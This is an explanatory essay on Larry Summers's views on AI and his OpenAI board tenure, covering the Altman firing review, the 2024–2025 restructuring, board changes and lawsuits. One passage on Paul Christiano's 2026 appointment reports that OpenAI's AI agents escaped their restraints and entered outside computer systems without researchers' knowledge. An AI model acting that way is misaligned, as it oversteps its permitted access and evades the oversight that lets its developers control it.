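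The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without a similar speedup. Recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching a good answer, without a matching jump in how good their answers are. People also chose the problems, all of which gave quick and clear feedback, unlike much real research.

Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to propose research based on papers available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to those people chose but did much worse on specific approaches. The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly.

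Summers was right that AI would help to build better AI, and this is now happening faster than his cautious answer to Walker suggested. He also suggested that this could cause progress to accelerate suddenly, which remains unproven. Each generation of AI would have to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Regulation without a slowdown

If AI does speed up its own development, governments may have less time to deal with mistakes. Summers took this as a reason for a strong public role, but was vague about what it should involve. He told Walker that officials should know what was going on and have close relationships with the main companies. He was reluctant to support nationalizing AI, noting that the United States had never nationalized computing even though its military depended on it. He also warned that setting up one structure too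 early could do harm if it led in the wrong direction.

On Markus' Academy, Summers said his instincts favored "fast feedback and adaptation" over extensive planning, though he had very little confidence on the subject. That approach suits problems that people can notice quickly and reverse, but it works less well for self-improving AI, because a serious error could spread through several generations of models before anyone noticed it.

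The best-known proposal for slowing AI development, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop safety rules. Its supporters wanted a pause mainly because they believed the technology was moving faster than anyone's ability to control it. Summers's warning against slowing AI "for its own sake" does not address that argument.

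Some of the 2026 evidence supports their worry. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Safety could fall behind if AI speeds up work with clear scores more than it speeds up the judgment that safety research needs. The evidence is limited, since the test had only 92 pairs, and some safety problems also have clear scores.

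The two sides disagree about whether a slowdown can include rivals. Summers assumed that it would not, in which case the more careful developers would lose their lead while the others carried on. The open letter called for a pause that covered all the key companies and that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if necessary. If such an agreement were possible, the objection that a pause would "cede the field" would no longer be a good one. Without one, many people who favor a general pause would hesitate to slow down one country alone, though some would still prefer that to joining a dangerous race.

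Summers's other remarks to Walker bear on this premise, though he did not make the connection himself. He thought the supply of advanced chips was the main short-term limit on AI. Because chips are physical goods, governments can track them more easily than ideas, which makes an enforceable slowdown more plausible than he implied. He also recalled that early American manufacturers could not copy British textile mills from blueprints alone, which suggests that a leading country might be able to slow down a little without immediately losing its advantage. But he expected new ideas to let companies do more with the same chips, which would make it harder to tell from chip counts who was keeping to the agreement.

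## 2024–2025: OpenAI's restructuring and the end of the interviews

In May 2024, Summers defended Sam Altman in The Economist against two of the directors who had fired him. Over the next 18 months, OpenAI gave up much of the structure that had made the firing possible. When Bloomberg asked Summers how a takeover bid from Elon Musk might affect the restructuring, he put off answering.

### The review of Altman's firing

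Taylor (2023) announced on December 8, 2023 that he and Summers were overseeing an outside review of the firing and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary that was a few paragraphs long.

WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their discretion and had stated their reasons accurately. But it also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers recommended that the board stand by its decision to rehire Altman, and it did. The board also gave him back his seat, added three outside directors,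 tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline.

Very little would force a board to fire a chief executive, so the finding on Altman's conduct leaves open whether firing him was reasonable. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Two years later, Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the New Yorker had described memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever, that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew, also drawing on the New Yorker, reported that the review never produced a written report. Outsiders therefore cannot check how WilmerHale weighed such material.

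Taylor and Summers were not neutral either. They had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have stayed out would have undone that deal. Hiring an outside firm only partly solved this problem, because the firm reported to the two of them.

### Toner's criticism and the reply in The Economist

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, wrote in The Economist on May 26, 2024, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports the details Toner gave on a podcast two days later. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it, and that the directors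 learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also said that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her out after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that rated the rival company Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's.

Her criticism came soon after OpenAI dissolved its team on the long-term risks of AI, whose two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Leike said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Reporters had also found a clause under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it.

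Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on May 30. They repeated WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the firing. They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months (Business Insider, 2024, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*).

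The point about safety does not refute Toner, because she too denied that an advance in the technology had frightened the board. She complained that directors cannot oversee safety, or anything else, if they cannot believe the chief executive. The answer on ChatGPT explains why the launch might have seemed too minor to mention, but not whether Altman told the board. The new directors' own experience of Altman was better evidence, and few people had more of it. But he was under review for about half of those six months and had strong reason to be open. Toner said the old directors had taken years to see the pattern in his behavior.

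Toner's account has weaknesses too. She was on the losing side of the dispute, and her most serious charge concerns private conversations between Altman and other directors. Readers of The Economist had to decide which pair of insiders to believe without seeing the evidence.

Both pairs wanted governments to regulate AI, but they differed on how far to trust OpenAI in the meantime. Taylor and Summers pointed to a new safety committee led by directors and to the company's voluntary commitments to the White House. Both measures are forms of self-governance, which Toner and McCauley had just argued would fail under commercial pressure.

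### The December 2024 proposal

OpenAI's next plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. On December 27, 2024, the company proposed turning its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would run OpenAI, while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

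The main argument for the plan was financial. Altman estimated that reaching AGI would cost trillions of dollars, and investors providing money on that scale would want ordinary shares. A $40 billion funding deal with the Japanese firm SoftBank initially required OpenAI to become fully for-profit, according to *OpenAI’s big reversal on its planned restructuring* (Oreskovic, 2025). Separating the company from the nonprofit would also have ended the conflict between a charity's mission and a company's need to earn money.

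Critics replied that this conflict was the reason for having the nonprofit in charge, and that its directors held control of OpenAI on the public's behalf and could not simply hand it to investors. The nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the plan, calculated that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

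The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to act on these objections. They supervise charities much more closely than ordinary companies, and they could oversee OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it. If the business separated from the charity, they would lose most of that oversight.

### Musk's bid and Summers's answer

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now owned a competitor, xAI, was already suing to stop the restructuring. The offer was more than three times the reported value of the stake the nonprofit was due to receive. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Musk would have bought control as well, but the offer made it harder for the board to argue that control was worth little. Altman rejected the offer at once and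 said Musk was probably trying to slow OpenAI down.

The next day, Summers told Bloomberg Television that the board had "not received any formal communication of any kind outside of media reports", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Director Larry Summers Says He Has Not Received Musk Bid* (2025). Asked whether the bid could complicate the restructuring, he said OpenAI would address that "if and when the board actually receives an offer".

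This was probably not a Wall Street Week interview. Bloomberg's story credits Westin with assistance, so he may have asked the questions, but it does not name the program. February 11 was a Tuesday and Wall Street Week comes out at the end of the week, but the program could have reused the interview that Friday.

Summers was right not to guess how he would vote on an offer the board had not received. But he had explained harder financial questions on Bloomberg for years, and he could have said more about the restructuring without revealing anything confidential. For example, he could have explained that a charity's directors need to get a fair price for its assets, and how they might set a price on control.

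### How the nonprofit kept some control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to separate from the nonprofit. The business would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI said it made the decision after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and Altman said Musk's lawsuit did not influence it. OpenAI had not answered Oreskovic's questions about whether the nonprofit would have a real veto and whether new investors could dilute its control.

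In September, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, after the attorneys general secured 20 conditions in return for not objecting. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The table is based mainly on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

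| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the PBC's directors; can block decisions on safety and security |
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
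| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the shares, by a 2023 report, and all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold in 15 years |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

The nonprofit's strongest power is its Safety and Security Committee's authority to order OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair must be a nonprofit director who is not on the PBC's board. The company must also give the nonprofit access to its research, models and employees.

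Other conditions let the attorneys general monitor how this works. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff every quarter, and the company must give 21 days' notice before it narrows the nonprofit's rights. The PBC also had to adopt OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead. That promise may be weaker than it looks, because Tech Brew reported that Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in his notes that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival in 2019.

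The nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors has two weaknesses. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. For his last three weeks as a director, Summers had to put the mission first as a member of the nonprofit's board, but as a member of the PBC's board he had to weigh it against shareholders' returns on most matters.

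Summers was not on the safety committee. Its members in November 2025 were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. They served part-time and had no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain statement. Whitmer doubted that four volunteers would block a product worth billions of dollars. The nonprofit's right to extra shares adds to the pressure by giving it a reason to prefer speed. It would receive those shares only if OpenAI's value rose to about $5 trillion, from about $500 billion in October.

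The nonprofit also lost its claim on AGI. Microsoft's license now covers AGI until 2032, so the board can no longer end Microsoft's access by deciding that OpenAI has built it.

Not For Private Gain judged the result much better than the December proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The old structure was clearly stronger on paper, but when its directors fired the chief executive in 2023, he was soon reinstated. Holding back one model is a smaller step than firing him, so staff and investors might accept it more easily, and the attorneys general could support it. The new arrangement could work better than the old one on safety if the committee is willing to use its power, but it gives the public much less protection on anything else, such as lobbying.

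OpenAI's public benefit corporation is close to the "corporation with a conscience" that Summers had called for on Wall Street Week in December 2023. But OpenAI had a stricter duty to its mission when he joined its board that year than when he left.

### A director with a television contract

As a director, Summers owed loyalty to OpenAI and had to keep its board's discussions private. He could not tell viewers what the attorneys general were demanding or what the nonprofit would accept in return for giving up control, because Microsoft and Musk would have heard it too. He could explain OpenAI's published plans and talk about AI and the economy in general.

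These duties still allowed him to speak about some of what happened in the boardroom. In The Economist, he and Taylor described how Altman treated the board, which outsiders could not have known. A director with a bad impression of Altman could hardly have published it and kept working with him. The public was therefore much more likely to hear directors' praise than their doubts, and had good reason to discount the praise.

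Bloomberg disclosed Summers's OpenAI board seat and his paid role at Bloomberg, but not always together. Its story on Musk's bid called him an OpenAI director in the headline but did not mention that Bloomberg paid him, while its program notes often left out OpenAI. Westin or an on-screen caption may have mentioned the board seat on air, but the written record does not show whether they did. The omission matters little in an interview about inflation but more in one about AI, because Bloomberg was paying a director of an AI company that its own reporters covered.

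With Summers on OpenAI's board, viewers heard a director commit the company to cooperating with officials, and another time they learned that Musk's bid had not formally reached the board. But they lost an independent judge of OpenAI. A former Treasury Secretary with no seat on the board could have told them whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, which was one of the largest questions in charity finance that year.

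The last known edition with Summers, *Larry Summers on the Fed, Argentina Elections, Hinton on AI* (2025), came out on November 1, 2025, four days after the restructuring. It also carried Hinton's warning about AI. The abstract does not mention OpenAI and gives no sign that Westin asked Summers about the restructuring or Hinton's warning, though it is too short to rule out a question about the restructuring. As an OpenAI director, Summers would have been an obvious person to ask about both.

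### The end of both roles

Later that month a US House committee released emails between Summers and Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. On Monday, November 17, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of staying in contact with Epstein and would step back from public commitments. He resigned from OpenAI's board that Wednesday. Metz reported that a Bloomberg News spokesperson had confirmed Summers was also giving up his paid television role. OpenAI thanked him for his contributions, and he said he was "excited about the potential of the company". Neither gave any sign of disagreement over how OpenAI was run.

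### OpenAI's board and Musk's lawsuit in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank CEOs, David Vélez of the Latin American digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC. Taylor still chaired both. OpenAI was considering going public as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Vélez and Vince restore some of the financial standing the board lost when Summers left. They also have the same divided duties he had, which a stock market listing would make harder to manage.

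Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September. OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time because its AI agents had escaped their restraints and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was much more direct about the danger than Summers had been as a director. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he called these numbers subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders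 can verify.

The attorneys general had given the nonprofit until late October 2026 to add a second director who was not also on the PBC's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition. It also addresses a complaint from Not For Private Gain, which had asked for a new director with expertise in safety. But he has only one vote on the committee, and OpenAI's critics remain doubtful about the wider board. Tech Brew wrote in April that Altman's allies had filled it.

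In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not establish that the restructuring was good for the charity or the public. In June a federal judge dismissed xAI's separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). That case was about a former xAI engineer, not about who controls OpenAI.
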